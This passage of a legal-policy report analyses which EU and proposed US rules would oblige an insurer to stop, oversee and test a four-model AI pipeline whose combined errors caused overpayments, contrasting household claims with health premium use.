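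None of these bills is close to passing. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act*. WLRN reported on 16 September that the Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors had announced it but not yet introduced it, and that the House was about to leave until after the November elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the elections.

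### The insurer's duties under these laws

The household claims pipeline probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not for paying household claims. If the pipeline isn't high-risk, Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26 don't require the insurer to build a way to stop it, appoint an overseer or get vendor B to sign an agreement.

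The Product Liability Directive doesn't help either. It compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for higher premiums, which are a purely financial loss, and it doesn't cover the insurer's own €1.26 million. The American bills would at most apply to the vendors. The insurer does have to follow EU financial law, notably the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes the management of most insurers ultimately responsible for IT risks and requires regular testing of IT systems. The act's main purpose is to keep financial services running. A supervisor could reasonably ask under these rules how the pipeline would be shut down, but an insurer could pass every continuity test without ever having tried to shut it down.

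If the insurer used the same four models to set health insurance premiums, the same errors would lead it to overcharge every customer by 12.6%. This pipeline would be high-risk, and the Act's rules would apply to it from December 2027. Because the insurer connected the models and uses the result under its own name, it would probably be both the provider and the deployer. The same company would then have to provide a way to stop the system, appoint the overseer and disable the system if it didn't conform to the Act.

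The Act would also fix the mistake that made the overpayments hard to notice. As Gardhouse and colleagues quote it, Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy of the system, so the insurer would need a figure for all four models together, not just a 5% limit for each. If it declared an error of 8%, an actual error of 12.6% would put the system out of conformity, and Article 20 would oblige the insurer to correct or disable it. This is much more useful than the deployer's duty to suspend, which applies only when there is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is hard to show that being overcharged by an eighth endangers any of these.

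| Task | Household claims pipeline | Health premium pipeline, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a way to stop the pipeline | No specific duty | Insurer, as provider |
| Give someone authority to oversee it | No specific duty | Insurer, as deployer |
| State the accuracy of the four models together | No specific duty | Insurer, as provider |
| Cancel jobs inside vendor B's agent | Depends on the contract | Insurer and B must agree in writing on the help the insurer needs |
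| Reverse instructions that other companies have accepted | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Test the stop on the pipeline in use | Only general IT testing | No clear duty beyond general IT testing |

An insurer that is a financial institution under EU law can also fulfil its Article 26 duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the financial rules on internal governance. The wording refers to monitoring, and it is uncertain whether following those rules also satisfies the duty to suspend, which is in the same paragraph of Article 26, so the safe course is to assume that it doesn't.

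The last two rows are empty even for the health premium pipeline. If the overseer halts it at 5 p.m., the bank may still collect that evening's inflated premiums, and no article requires anyone to tell the bank. No article clearly requires her to have tested the stop button on the pipeline her employer actually runs, either. Her employer can require both in her job description, and a supervisor can check whether it has done so by asking for the date of the last test.
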